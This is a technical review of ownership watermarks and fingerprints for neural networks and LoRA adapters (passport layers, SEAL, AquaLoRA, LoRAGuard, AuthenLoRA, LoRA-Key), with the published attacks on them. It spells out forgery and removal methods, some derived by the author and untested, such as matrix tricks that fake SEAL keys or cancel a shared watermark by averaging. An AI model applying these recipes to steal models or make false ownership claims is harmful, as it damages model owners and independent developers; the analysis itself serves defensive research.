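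The attack was tested on six watermarking or fingerprinting schemes. Fingerprinting identifies a model by its existing behaviour, without embedding anything. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, the claimant and the victim used different network designs and separate halves of the data. For a trigger-set scheme by Adi and others, 94.3% of the altered images produced the claimed answers on the victim's model. This exceeded both the 29% threshold, set midway between independent and copied models, and the strictest threshold considered, 48%.

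Against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, about 68% of the altered images worked, which was enough to pass every threshold for that task. Across all tests, every scheme failed at the midway thresholds, and only one resisted at the strictest. Generating the images took 9 to 19 minutes, plus the time to train the helper models. The claimant's model could also be much less accurate than the victim's. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3% at the midway thresholds.

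*FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, independent models appeared about as close to the claimant's model as real copies. *FIT-Print* proposes fingerprints aimed at a specified target as a defence.

Liu and colleagues consider two other defences:

- The verifier trains some independent models and tries the claimant's evidence on them. If these also look stolen, the verifier rejects the claim. A claimant who can query those models often enough might learn to avoid them, so the verifier has to limit the number of claims or make them expensive.
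- The victim trains the model to resist altered images. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the success of the altered images from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and took 3 to 30 times as long as normal training. The 32.5% would still pass the midway threshold of 29% for the scheme by Adi and others.

They did not test marks in the weights, which they regard as too easy to remove. The attack should be much weaker against such marks when the victim trained from scratch. Independently trained classifiers make similar mistakes, but the order and signs of their weights depend on random starting values, so a key fitted to one network should match another no better than chance.

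The exception is a model fine-tuned from someone else's. Fan and colleagues' forged keys survived fine-tuning, so a key forged for a public base model would probably also pass verification on many models later fine-tuned from it. A claimant could register such a key the day the base model is released, then claim the fine-tuned models as they appear. The verifier can catch this by testing the key on the base model, which should not contain a watermark that was embedded in a later model.

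For LoRA adapters, the verifier can subtract the base model, but independent adapters for the same model and task still resemble each other. Kawamoto and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.424 between them. A claimant could exploit this if the scheme applies an unhashed random key to the whole update. The claimant trains an adapter for a popular task, scales its update to length 1 and multiplies it by 5, then adds the result to each key column that should give 1 and subtracts it from each column that should give 0. If the key's entries have variance 1, each column's product with a stranger's update, also scaled to length 1, would average about 2.1 on the intended side of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. About 98% of the bits would then match what the claimant intended. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the addition is about 1/800 as long as the column, so it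 would be hard to see.

Nobody has published a test of this attack on adapters. The verifier could guard against it by training a few adapters for the same task and trying the key on them, much as Liu and colleagues suggest for trigger sets. A hashed message would also block the attack, because the message depends on the columns and the claimant would have to know it before choosing them.

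## Forging passports, from normalisation layers to SEAL

Hashing the key and registering it early both stop a forger from fitting a key to a finished model. In 2019, Fan and colleagues proposed another defence, making the model's accuracy depend on the key. A forger could still invent a key, but the network would perform badly with it. Passport schemes and SEAL's check for third parties both follow this idea.

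### A layer that needs a secret input

After normalisation, a layer multiplies each filter's output by a scale γ and adds a bias β. An ordinary model file lists both numbers for every filter. A passport layer instead computes them from its own filters W and two secret inputs, the passports P_γ and P_β:

γ = Avg(W * P_γ)

β = Avg(W * P_β)

The star stands for convolution, with the passport in place of an image, and Avg averages the result over all positions.

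Suppose the toy layer is a single filter that covers one pixel at a time, with weights (0.5, -0.2, 0.1) for three input channels, so only the passport's average value in each channel matters. If P_γ has averages (1, 1, 0) and P_β has (0, 1, 1), the layer computes γ = 0.3 and β = -0.1, and turns a normalised value of 2 into 0.3 × 2 - 0.1 = 0.5. Swapping the two passports gives γ = -0.1, β = 0.3 and an output of 0.1. A real layer has hundreds of filters, and a wrong passport distorts the output of every one.

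Fan and colleagues also wrote a readable mark into the signs of the scales. During training, a sign loss adds max(0.1 - γb, 0) for each filter, where γ is the filter's scale and b is +1 or -1 according to the owner's message. For a scale of 0.3, the loss is 0 if b is +1 and 0.4 if b is -1. A layer with 256 filters holds 256 bits, or 32 letters of text.

The owner can distribute the passport with the model. Everyone then needs it to run the network, which runs about 10% slower. Alternatively, the owner can keep the passport private and train the network to work both with ordinary public values of γ and β and with the values from the passport. This more than doubles the training time. Users receive only the public values, and the owner produces the passport in a dispute.

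### The first forgery tests

Fan and colleagues tested forged passports on two classifiers. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Network and data | No passport layers | Genuine passport | Random passport | Best forgery by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.12 | 90.91 | about 10 | 84 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.85 | 94.62 | about 10 | 70 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.26 | 68.31 | about 1 | 40 to 44 |
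| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.25 | 75.52 | about 1 | 35 to 38 |

With random passports, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. For the last column, the forger had the owner's full training data, froze the weights and trained only the scales and biases.

An insider who has the genuine passport can start a forgery from it. On CIFAR-100, changing 10% of the signs lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and changing half lowered it by about 50. Fan and colleagues concluded that nobody could replace the signature without losing accuracy.

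They used these tests to set the verifier's tolerance at 3 points for AlexNet and 20 points for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 tolerance is very loose, because a forger who reached 75% on CIFAR-10 would pass and the best forgery had already reached 70%.

### A branch for the passport alone

The sign loss constrains the same filters that have to recognise images, which can damage the model. Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, retrained an AlexNet on CIFAR-100 with DeepIPR, the later version of these passports. The public version of the network scored 32.70%, compared with 68.79% without a watermark. This was the worst result in their 16 test settings.

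Passport-Aware Normalization (2020) avoids most of the loss by giving the passport a separate branch. This branch has its own averages and spreads for normalisation, and a small two-layer network that turns Avg(W * P) into suitable scales and biases, so the filters no longer have to produce them directly. The owner trains both branches together, removes the passport branch before release and puts it back in a dispute. The released version scored 68.14% in the setting where DeepIPR scored 32.70%.

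### Training a substitute passport

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, showed that forgers could do much better than the 2019 tests suggested. To check first that scales other than the owner's could work, they took a ResNet-18 with one passport layer of 64 filters, started the scales from various combinations of +1 and -1, and fine-tuned the model on all of CIFAR-10. Accuracy returned to about 94.7%, but only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's.

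A thief with little data has a harder search, because scales rarely change sign during training. Fan and colleagues suggest that a scale near zero almost switches its filter off, which leaves too weak a training signal to push it across, though they offer no proof. Chen and colleagues get around this by training the scales through a small extra network. The forger:

1. finds the passport layers, which is easy because their scales and biases are missing from the file
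2. fills the gaps with scales of 1 and biases of 0
3. adds a small network after each set of scales, which takes all of them together and returns corrected ones
4. trains the scales, the biases and the small networks on a few labelled images, leaving the model's weights alone
5. records the corrected scales

With γ as the list of a layer's scales, the correction is

γ'' = γ + V₂ f(V₁γ + b₁) + b₂

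where V₁, V₂, b₁ and b₂ are trainable and f is LeakyReLU, a version of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The hidden layer has an eighth as many numbers as the layer has filters. Because each corrected scale depends on all the others, training can move many of them across zero together. A version that corrected each scale separately worked less well, especially in networks with many passport layers.

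The table compares this attack with training the scales directly. The data column gives the forger's share of the original training set:

| Data set and network | Data | Genuine passport | Direct training | With the small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 10% | 90.20 | 83.62 | 88.16 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 2% | 90.20 | 64.82 | 84.22 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10% | 75.05 | 70.73 | 73.26 |
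| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2% | 75.05 | 53.91 | 70.12 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-18 | 10% | 70.90 | 57.17 | 66.89 |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-18 | 10% | 55.43 | 24.93 | 47.85 |

Every ResNet-18 forgery in the last column would pass the 20-point tolerance. The AlexNet forgery passes the 3-point tolerance with 10% of the data but not with 2%. Chen and colleagues summarise their result as a gap of less than 2 points with less than 10% of the data, which fits their CIFAR results better than their results on the two Caltech collections. The Caltech rows are for networks with ten passport layers, and when only the last three layers were protected, the Caltech-101 forgery came within 0.3 points of the genuine passport.

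The forger doesn't need the owner's images. In another test, the owner trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and the forger used the other 10,000. The model scored 92.17% with the forged passport and 93.12% with the genuine one. When the forger had only 2,000 images, the score with the forged passport fell to 85.67%. With all 10,000, about 92% of the forged signs differed from the owner's. Unrelated signatures would differ in about half their signs, so the forged signature was close to the owner's with every sign flipped, though it still counts as a different signature.

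### From forged scales to a forged passport

The attack produces a list of scales and biases, but a strict verifier would also ask for the passport that generates them. For 2019-style passport layers, the attacker can find one with simple algebra. In the toy layer, a passport with averages (0.6, 0, 0) gives γ = 0.3 and one with averages (0, 0.5, 0) gives β = -0.1, the same values the owner's passports gave.

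A real layer has one such equation for each filter. The third layer of Fan and colleagues' AlexNet has 384 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 numbers. The passport affects the scales through 1,728 sums, one for each number in a filter. The forger therefore has 384 equations in 1,728 unknowns and can normally solve them. The resulting passport may look like noise, but Fan and colleagues allow random patterns as passports.

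The same algebra also works against owners who keep the passport private. In that case, the published model contains working scales and biases, and a forger can solve for a passport that reproduces them. This needs no data or training, and the forged passport gives exactly the public model's accuracy. The signs of the public scales determine the signature, so the forgery fails only if the verifier requires a readable message or an earlier date.

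Passport-Aware Normalization may allow a second forgery, because the published model lacks the passport branch and the verifier has to take it from the claimant, including its small network. A forger could supply a network that ignores its input and always returns the public scales and biases, so any passport would give full accuracy. These two forgeries are deductions from the published formulas, not experimental results. If they work, accuracy is very weak evidence of ownership whenever the model also runs without the passport.

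### Making the signature a hash of the passport

Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*, also concluded that accuracy alone cannot settle ownership, because a large network leaves room for many working passports. They assumed the attacker has the genuine passport, as a former employee might, or anyone after an open dispute. The attacker changes this passport as much as possible while keeping the accuracy and the signs. The paper reports that both the 2019 passports and the separate branch fail against this attack.

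In their scheme, the signature is a hash of the passport. The owner computes the hash before training, and the sign loss writes it into the signs of the scales. The verifier checks that the model works with the claimant's passport and that these signs match the passport's hash. As with NeuralMark's hashed key, a forger can do no better than guess. If the signature has 256 bits and the verifier tolerates 5% errors, a guess has about one chance in 2^189 of passing.

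They used MD5, an old hash function for which cryptographers can make two inputs with the same hash. Making such pairs is not enough to forge a passport, because the forged passport must hash to the signs it produces.

With the hash, the owner can no longer choose the message, and anyone who sees the passport can compute the mark. An owner who wants a different passport for each customer must also retrain the model each time. Xu and colleagues avoid this retraining with a chameleon hash, which behaves like an ordinary hash except that the holder of a secret key can find other inputs with the same output. The owner can then issue many passports, each with its own certificate, that all hash to one signature.

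Customers therefore also hold passports that match the signature, and the verifier runs four tests to tell them from the owner:

- the model reaches a minimum accuracy with the passport
- the signs of the scales match the claimed signature, with at most 5% errors
- the passport and certificate hash to the same signs
- the certificate decodes to readable text

The owner's certificate contains readable text, while the customers' certificates are random-looking numbers. The public key has to be the owner's registered one, because a forger who could use a new key pair would know its secret key and could find a certificate to match a fitted passport. The readable text would then be the only obstacle to forgery.

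Xu and colleagues found that the separate passport branch tolerates small errors in a passport, because averaging and the small network smooth them out. They added a direct connection from the passport to the scales and biases. When they gave five customers their own copies of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each copy scored close to the unmarked model's 95% with its own passport and below 21% with anybody else's. These passports cost almost no accuracy. The table shows averages over four image collections and two types of normalisation, in percent:

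| Scheme | AlexNet, public version | AlexNet, with passport | ResNet-18, public version | ResNet-18, with passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 67.79 | | 71.69 | |
| DeepIPR | 60.23 | 63.57 | 66.08 | 67.06 |
| Passport-Aware Normalization | 67.49 | 66.28 | 71.83 | 71.70 |
| Trapdoor Normalization | 67.28 | 66.19 | 71.67 | 71.39 |
| CHIP | 67.64 | 67.64 | 72.01 | 72.02 |

### Inventing a key for SEAL's extraction

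SEAL also calls its secret matrices passports, but it has no hash. Extraction applies a claimant's private B and A to the published pair, as B†B'A'A†. Oh and colleagues concede that a forger who knows the scheme can make this formula return any matrix. The forger picks a matrix C_f that has an inverse and any full-rank A_f of the right shape, and computes

B_f = B'A' A_f† C_f⁻¹

The verifier then extracts B_f† B'A' A_f†. Since B'A'A_f† equals B_f C_f, the result is B_f† B_f C_f, which is C_f.

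The easiest choice is A_f = A', which gives B_f = B'C_f⁻¹. In the toy adapter, B' has rows (1.2, -0.8), (1.6, 0.6) and (1.2, -0.8). If the forger wants C_f to have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then B_f has rows (1.2, -2.0), (1.6, -1.0) and (1.2, -2.0). The product B_f C_f A' equals the published update, and extraction returns C_f exactly. For a rank-32 adapter, C_f could be a 32 × 32 greyscale image of the forger's own logo.

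This forgery takes a few matrix multiplications and no data. The forger's extracted watermark matches perfectly, while the true owner's may match only weakly if the thief has fine-tuned the adapter, so a verifier who judged by the quality of the match would favour the forger.

### The fidelity check and the blending experiment

Oh and colleagues therefore tell third parties to use the fidelity check instead. A claimant's first matrix, C_a, must reproduce the published update. With the second, C_b, the model must score within 0.5 points of its C_a score for LLaMA-2-7B, 3.7 for Mistral-7B and 0.3 for Gemma-2B. They argue that a forger's second matrix would lower the score, since B and A were not trained with it.

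Their experiment replaced C_p with a mixture of C_p and an attacker's matrix R:

C_t = (1 - s)C_p + sR

Oh and colleagues raised the attacker's share s from 0 to 1 and measured accuracy on the commonsense questions. The gap exceeded the threshold once s passed 0.6. They say this means the forged matrix must be 60% similar to the genuine one, but by their definition s measures dissimilarity. At s = 0.6 the mixture is 40% C_p and 60% R, and it still passes.

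"Similar" could also mean correlated. If R is independent of C_p and their entries are about the same size, the mixture at s = 0.6 has a correlation of 0.4/√(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.55 with C_p. That is close to 60%, but Oh and colleagues define the axis by shares, not correlation.

The experiment rules out a forger who uses the owner's B and A with a random second matrix. No real forger is in that position, because anyone without C_p cannot make the mixture, and anyone who has the owner's private B and A probably has C_p too. The check also lets claimants supply their own B and A, so a forger can pick a pair for which a second matrix is easy to find. Oh and colleagues cite the attack by Chen and colleagues but test only the mixture in their own ambiguity experiment.

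### What the appendix proves

An appendix to the SEAL paper offers a proof that one pair of outer matrices cannot serve two passports. Suppose a forger fixes B_f and A_f, both of rank r, and finds matrices C_1 and C_2 with

B_f C_1 A_f = B_f C_2 A_f = B'A'

The algebra is correct. Subtracting gives B_f(C_1 - C_2)A_f = 0, and multiplying by B_f† on the left and A_f† on the right gives C_1 = C_2.

But under the fidelity check, only C_a has to reproduce the published adapter. C_b only has to score about as well, so the two products don't have to be equal. If they did, the true owner would also fail, because BCA and BC_pA are different updates. Oh and colleagues assume this difference in their definition of verification.

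In the rest of the appendix, Oh and colleagues argue that forgery would not be worthwhile, because a forger would need the training data and would have to repeat the joint training with two matrices, which would take as much work as training a new adapter. The argument holds only if the second matrix has to be very different from the first. They add that the owner's genuine pair would still pass. That doesn't resolve the dispute, because in an ambiguity attack the forger only needs both claims to pass.

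### Two matrices that are almost the same

A claimant can exploit the gap in the proof without any training. The following submission is a deduction from the published algorithm, not an experimental result. The claimant submits:

- B' and A' from the published adapter, in place of B and A
- the identity matrix as C_a
- 1.001 times the identity matrix as C_b

C_a is the identity, so B'C_aA' equals B'A' and the claim passes the first test. C_b increases every entry of the update by 0.1%, so 2.4 becomes 2.4024 in the toy adapter. This should hardly affect the score, and if it does, the claimant can use a factor of 1.0001 instead. As printed, the algorithm does not check that C_a and C_b differ, so submitting the identity twice would give a gap of zero.

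A stricter threshold cannot help because the forger's gap can be smaller than the owner's, in which case any threshold that rejects the forger also rejects the owner.

A verifier might object to an identity matrix, but the forger can disguise it by choosing a random invertible matrix C_f and submitting B'C_f⁻¹ and A' together with C_f and 1.001 × C_f. Adding a little noise to 1.001 × C_f hides that it is a multiple of C_f.

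### A minimum distance

The obvious fix is to require a minimum difference between C_a and C_b, but the published SEAL procedure has no such rule. Chen and colleagues use a minimum difference to judge attacks rather than prevent them, counting a forged passport as a success only if it differs sufficiently from the genuine one.

Comparing the two matrices directly would not work, because the forger chooses the outer matrices and can make a tiny change to the update look enormous. In the toy adapter, the forger could divide the first column of B' and the second row of A' by 1,000, and submit

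- C_a, with rows (1000, 0) and (0, 1000)
- C_b, with rows (1000, 10000) and (0, 1000)

C_a and C_b have a cosine similarity of only 0.14. With C_a in the middle, the product is the published update. Replacing C_a with C_b changes only the entries in the third column, each by at most 0.016, so the whole update changes by about 0.35% of its size.

The verifier should instead compare the two updates, BC_aA and BC_bA, which do not depend on how the forger splits them into matrices. This would catch the 1.001 forgery and the lopsided matrices. Setting a minimum distance between the updates requires knowing how far apart the owner's two usually are, but Oh and colleagues give thresholds only for the scores.

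In their obfuscation experiment, a Gemma-2B adapter cut to rank 1 reportedly kept its accuracy, which suggests a way to pass this stricter check. A forger could choose C_b so that it keeps only the strongest direction of each update. The two updates would then be very far apart if SEAL spreads updates evenly across directions. Otherwise they would be close, and the verifier would reject the claim. The accuracy would also have to hold to within Gemma's 0.3 points.

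A forger with some data could train C_b instead, which has far fewer entries than the adapter. The forger would reward good task scores and distance from the published update, much like the attack that Liu, Weng and colleagues describe for image classifiers. For an adapter trained on public data, requiring a minimum distance therefore means that forgery takes some training rather than none, but doesn't prevent it.

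### Fixing the matrices in advance

A hash would protect SEAL better, as it did the passports in normalisation layers. The owner would derive both C and C_p from a hash of a name and a secret number, then train as before. A forger would have to derive matrices the same way, and would get two unrelated random ones.

The forger can still make C_a reproduce the adapter by placing it between B'C_a⁻¹ and A'. Replacing C_a with C_b gives B'(C_a⁻¹C_b)A', which scrambles the 32 directions and should ruin the score. Other choices of outer matrices replace C_a⁻¹C_b with a matrix that has the same eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it preserves. For two random matrices these are generally far from 1, so no choice brings the second update close to the published one. The forger would need task data to search for a scrambled version that works.

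Registration is simpler and does more. If the owner commits to B, A, C and C_p before releasing the adapter, every forgery above must have a later date, because it is computed from the released B' and A'. The owner can then rely on extraction without the fidelity check, since extraction was distrusted only because anyone could invent a key afterwards. Extraction also suits a dispute better because it tolerates small changes to the adapter, which the fidelity check does not.

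The owner could also register a hash of the unwatermarked adapter file, which would settle who had an unaltered copy first. SEAL improves on this only when the copy has changed, since the registered matrices can still be used to detect a trace of the original.

Registration does not prevent false claims against independent developers. Extraction responds to any overlap between two updates, so a claimant could register a SEAL adapter for a popular task and then accuse people who trained their own adapters for it. As with other registered keys, the verifier would need to test the claim on independently trained adapters first.

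## LoRA watermarks read from a model's outputs

A thief can add a stolen adapter to the base model on a private server and sell access, so that customers receive only the generated text or images. The owner of a SEAL adapter then cannot extract the secret matrix, because extraction requires B' and A'.

Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *iSeal*, treat this as the normal case for language models. They say thieves often obtain a model through an internal leak or security breach and run the copy as a public service. They consider access to the weights impractical in a lawsuit, because a dishonest claimant could accuse a competitor to get its model. A neutral expert could examine the weights in confidence, but the claimant would first need evidence from the service's answers.

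Four LoRA-based schemes therefore put the mark in the outputs. The attacker still holds the weights and can prune, retrain or merge them.

### AquaLoRA

The oldest of the four, from 2024, protects a customised copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It uses a LoRA adapter to write the mark, but the adapter is not the thing it protects. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A network called the U-Net removes noise from the latent step by step, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels. Some earlier schemes marked the decoder, which anyone can swap for a clean one. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, chose the U-Net because it contains whatever the customiser taught the model. The owner:

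1. trains an encoder that turns a 48-bit message into a fixed pattern in the latent, together with a reader network that recovers the message from the finished picture
2. trains an adapter of rank 320 until the U-Net, given a latent with the pattern, predicts the same noise as the unmarked U-Net predicts without it, so that it leaves the pattern in the picture
3. merges the adapter into the U-Net

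The adapter's update has a diagonal matrix between its two outer matrices, where SEAL has its secret matrix. The diagonal entries depend on the message, so the owner can give each customer a different mark without retraining.

The watermark decoder recovered 95.79% of the bits from unaltered images and 91.86% on average after distortions such as blurring and JPEG compression. Feng and colleagues allow at most one false alarm in a million, which requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to match. When they added another LoRA adapter to the watermarked models, the decoder recovered 92.64% of the bits in one test and 93.91% in another.

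They also fine-tuned a marked cartoon model on MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. The mark faded as training went on, but so did the cartoon style. They conclude that a thief cannot remove the mark without losing what made the model worth stealing. The choice of data favors that conclusion, because training on photographs weakens a model's cartoon style whether or not it carries a mark. A thief who trained on similar cartoons might keep more of the style.

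In their survey *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, Lee and Cho (2026) accept that AquaLoRA showed a trade-off between removing the mark and keeping the model useful, but say this does not establish that the mark survives later adaptation in general. They conjecture that survival depends more on whether the new training changes the parts of the network that produce the mark than on how many weights it changes. They think a fair test would keep the key, reader and threshold fixed and compare attacks that leave the model equally useful.

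Two customers can also combine their copies. Feng and colleagues tested this by averaging the weights of two models with different messages. The reader still returned the right bit about 96% of the time where the messages agreed, but returned a random bit where they disagreed. Two random 48-bit messages disagree in about 24 places, so each customer's message would match about 35 bits on average, well short of 41. The owner could still learn something from the surviving bits, which are the ones the two customers share.

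### LoRAGuard

*LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) watermarks the adapter itself with trigger words. The work starts from the fact that users add several adapters to one base model to give it several skills, and subtract an adapter to make a model forget one. An ordinary trigger fades as users add more adapters, and subtraction erases it almost completely.

LoRAGuard therefore trains two marks, which Lv and colleagues call yang and yin. The yang mark responds when someone adds the adapter, and the yin mark when someone subtracts it. In Flan-T5-large, a language model that they adapted to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the yang trigger "rdc" produces the answer "negative", and the yin trigger "tfv" produces "positive". In Stable Diffusion, the triggers produce pictures in a cartoon style and a striped-puppet style.

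Lv and colleagues train the marks with other adapters in place so that they keep working when adapters are combined. They pick three at random from a pool, or generate random ones if nobody has published adapters for the base model. With three other adapters added, both marks worked on every test input for Flan-T5-large, and accuracy on the reviews fell by about one point. In Stable Diffusion, at least 97% of the 36 pictures in each test showed the right style.

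With nine unrelated adapters, the model's accuracy dropped to 59%, and the two watermarks produced the expected answer on 100% and 68.33% of the trigger inputs. The lower figure is weak evidence of a watermark because the task has only two answers, so an unmarked model that guessed would give the expected one about half the time.

The pruning attack zeroed up to 90% of the weights, smallest first. On Flan-T5-large, the yin mark still worked almost every time and the yang mark more than 80% of the time. On Stable Diffusion, both stayed close to 100%, although the pictures became noticeably worse. The marks also reportedly survived fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, on 1,500 reviews for the language adapter and about ten pictures for each image adapter.

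LoRAGuard can train the mark on its own and then add it to a finished adapter, so an attacker might instead try to separate the two. Lv and colleagues tried this with independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, but it could not distinguish the mark from the rest of the adapter.

### AuthenLoRA

The owner needs query access to the model to check a watermark that relies on trigger words. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) marks every picture that the adapter helps to generate, so the owner can also check a picture found online. It uses AquaLoRA's latent pattern and message-dependent diagonal matrix, but trains the watermark and the artistic style together in one adapter.

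On four styles, the reader recovered 98.85% of the 48 bits. The tests on the weights gave these results:

- With five style adapters from the sharing site Civitai added, the reader still recovered more than 90% of the bits. With five random adapters, it recovered more than 97%.
- With the smallest 70% of the weights set to zero, the reader recovered 95% of the bits. More pruning quickly spoiled the pictures.
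- Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits caused hardly any errors.

The *AuthenLoRA* experiments do not include fine-tuning, the attack that damaged AquaLoRA.

AuthenLoRA needs a large adapter. The default rank is 320, which makes a 413 MB file. At rank 64 the file shrinks to 83 MB and the watermark reader still recovers 94.84% of the bits. At rank 32, the usual rank in the SEAL experiments, it recovers 58.27% and identifies no pictures. AuthenLoRA also has to adapt more of the U-Net than usual, because an adapter that changed only the attention layers recovered only 56.95% of the bits.

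### LoRA-Key

AuthenLoRA has to train a marked adapter for every new style. *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one watermark adapter per creator and adds it to each style adapter before release. In the paper's timings, protecting ten adapters took 5.10 hours with LoRA-Key, including 4.82 to train the watermark adapter, and 153.70 hours with AuthenLoRA.

The watermark adapter has to work alongside styles it wasn't trained with, so Wang and colleagues try to keep it from altering a picture's content. At each training step, they compute one weight change that would strengthen the watermark and another that would preserve the content, then subtract from the first its component in the direction of the second. For example, if the watermark change is (3, 4) and the content change is (1, 0), they apply (0, 4).

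The watermark reader recovered 98.23% of the bits for adapters that teach a subject and 99.96% for adapters that teach a style. Recovery fell only to 94.44% when Wang and colleagues combined five adapters. In the same tests on subject adapters, AuthenLoRA reached 94.27% and AquaLoRA 86.38%, both below the figures in their own papers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to interference between the watermark and the adapter in the same model. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas both older schemes started from version 1.5, which may explain part of the gap.

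Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that LoRA-Key is robust to fine-tuning, but they appear to have tested it only on fine-tuned base models. They recovered between 90.67% and 93.99% of the bits on three community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4. This shows that the watermark adapter works on a changed base model, but not what happens when a thief retrains the marked adapter. They also list pruning among the attacks they consider, but give no results for it.

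Reusing one watermark also creates a weakness that follows from arithmetic, though they do not test it. Suppose a thief collects 25 adapters from one creator, each the sum of a style update and the same watermark update. Subtracting the average of the 25 from any one of them cancels the watermark exactly. This leaves 96% of the wanted style and a mixture of the other 24. If the styles are unrelated and of equal size, that mixture is about a fifth as large as one style update. The attack would work less well on a creator whose adapters resemble each other, because subtracting the average would also remove the shared style.

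Removal would be even easier if the creator released the two adapters as one higher-rank adapter with their columns side by side, which is the simplest way to write their sum. A thief could then delete the watermark's columns. The creator can prevent this by refactoring the combined adapter before release, as attackers do against watermarks in the weights.

### The tests side by side

The table gives the share of bits read correctly, except for LoRAGuard, where it gives the share of trigger inputs that produced the expected answer. "Fine-tuning" means further training of the marked model or adapter.

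| Scheme | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Rounding to 4 bits | Other adapters added | Forged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AquaLoRA | not tested | mark and style both fade | not tested | about 93% with one | not tested |
| LoRAGuard | above 80% at 90% pruned | reported to survive | not tested | 100% and 68% with nine | not tested |
| AuthenLoRA | 95% at 70% pruned | not tested | nearly all bits | above 90% with five | not tested |
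| LoRA-Key | not tested | not tested | not tested | 94% with five | not tested |
| SEAL | trace of C until 99.9% pruned | trace of C after one epoch | not tested | not tested | one experiment |

Pruning and merging do little harm to any watermark whose designers tested against them. Fine-tuning is the exception, and AquaLoRA's is the only watermark reported to have failed.

Watermarks read from outputs have a clear advantage under obfuscation. Refactoring, merging and reordering leave the outputs the same apart from rounding, so the owner can still read the mark. SEAL also withstands refactoring, but after a merge and a reordering its owner has to align the weights before extracting the mark.

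A thief can also scale down an adapter by multiplying its update by a number below 1, which does change the outputs. Lv and colleagues varied this number from 0.1 to 2 on Flan-T5-large, and their watermarks worked more often as it rose. A lower number therefore hides the watermark better but also weakens the adapter.

### Filtering what the copy returns

Someone hosting the model can alter each output before sending it. For pictures, the strongest test in these papers is regeneration, in which the host adds noise to the finished picture and removes it with a clean copy of Stable Diffusion. After regeneration with version 2.1, AuthenLoRA's reader recovered 86.39% of the bits, or about 41.5 of 48, which is almost exactly at the threshold. It identified only 78% of the pictures. For AquaLoRA the figures were 86.83% and 75%. Wang and colleagues tested LoRA-Key against eight kinds of distortion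 but not regeneration.

An owner who can query the service can reduce bit errors by generating several pictures and taking a majority vote on each bit, because every picture carries the same message. If 14% of the bits are wrong in each picture and the errors vary from one picture to the next, a vote over nine pictures gets more than 99% of the bits right. The vote does not help with bits that are wrong every time, or when the owner has found only one picture.

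The pattern is a better target for an attacker. Feng and colleagues concede that AquaLoRA adds the same pattern to every picture with the same message, so an attacker who averages many latents can estimate it. They consider this hard in practice because the attacker also needs many similar unmarked pictures. AuthenLoRA and LoRA-Key compute their patterns from the message alone, so they should have the same weakness. A host who knew the pattern could subtract it from each picture, and a forger could add it to pictures the model never made.

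The host of a text model can filter prompts to try to block the owner's queries. Lv and colleagues tested two filters, ONION and RAP, against LoRAGuard. ONION deletes words that look out of place. At one setting, it caught 37% of inputs with the yang trigger and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary inputs. It caught no inputs with the yin trigger, and RAP caught none with either trigger. Most of the owner's queries would therefore get through.

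Xiong and colleagues point out that a claimant in a lawsuit has to reveal at least one prompt and its answer. The thief can then block that prompt or train the model to forget it, and can share it with others who hold copies. Their scheme, iSeal, marks whole language models and keeps part of the secret outside them. An encoder with a secret key scrambles the prompts, and the owner trains the model to unscramble them. The judge queries the service and accepts answers that are close enough, using an error-correcting code to repair small changes. Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal succeeded on 12 models against more than 10 attacks.

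A thief can also train a new adapter on the stolen adapter's outputs. SEAL's matrix would not survive this, because the new weights never contained it. A pattern in every picture might survive, because the new adapter would learn from marked examples. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a generator trained on a fully marked dataset reproduced the mark. None of the four LoRA papers tests this attack. Lv and colleagues discuss it but leave the defence to other methods.

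### What the evidence would prove

None of the four papers tests a forged claim of ownership, and none describes a real dispute in which an owner used its watermark. Lee and Cho state that detecting a watermark does not by itself establish legal ownership.

The three image schemes depend on a reader network that only the owner has. A forger could train another reader that returns the forger's message for images from the stolen adapter and random bits for all others. For a style adapter, this reader would need to learn little more than how to recognise the style. To forge a LoRAGuard watermark, an attacker needs a prompt with a surprising answer. Xiong and colleagues describe two existing methods, TRAP and ProFLingo, that search for such prompts without changing the model, and note that anyone with access to the service could find one this way and claim ownership. These attacks are deduced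 from how the schemes work, but they resemble forgeries that succeeded against older watermarks. An owner could block them by registering a hash of the reader, the message or the trigger before releasing the adapter.

False alarms have received more attention. *AuthenLoRA* tested several watermark readers on 500 unmarked pictures, and AquaLoRA's reader reported a watermark in all of them. The test counts any string other than all zeros or all ones as a false alarm, even if the string belongs to nobody. An owner checking for one particular message would accept a random string about three times in ten million. But if a platform had issued a million random messages and searched them all, roughly one unmarked picture in four would match some customer.

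AuthenLoRA reduces this risk by training its reader to return zeros for unmarked pictures, and its false alarm rate in the same test was 1.15%. But someone who can choose their own message could pick one with seven or fewer ones, which matches a string of zeros in at least 41 places, and then claim nearly every unmarked picture. To prevent this, a register would have to refuse such messages or assign messages at random.
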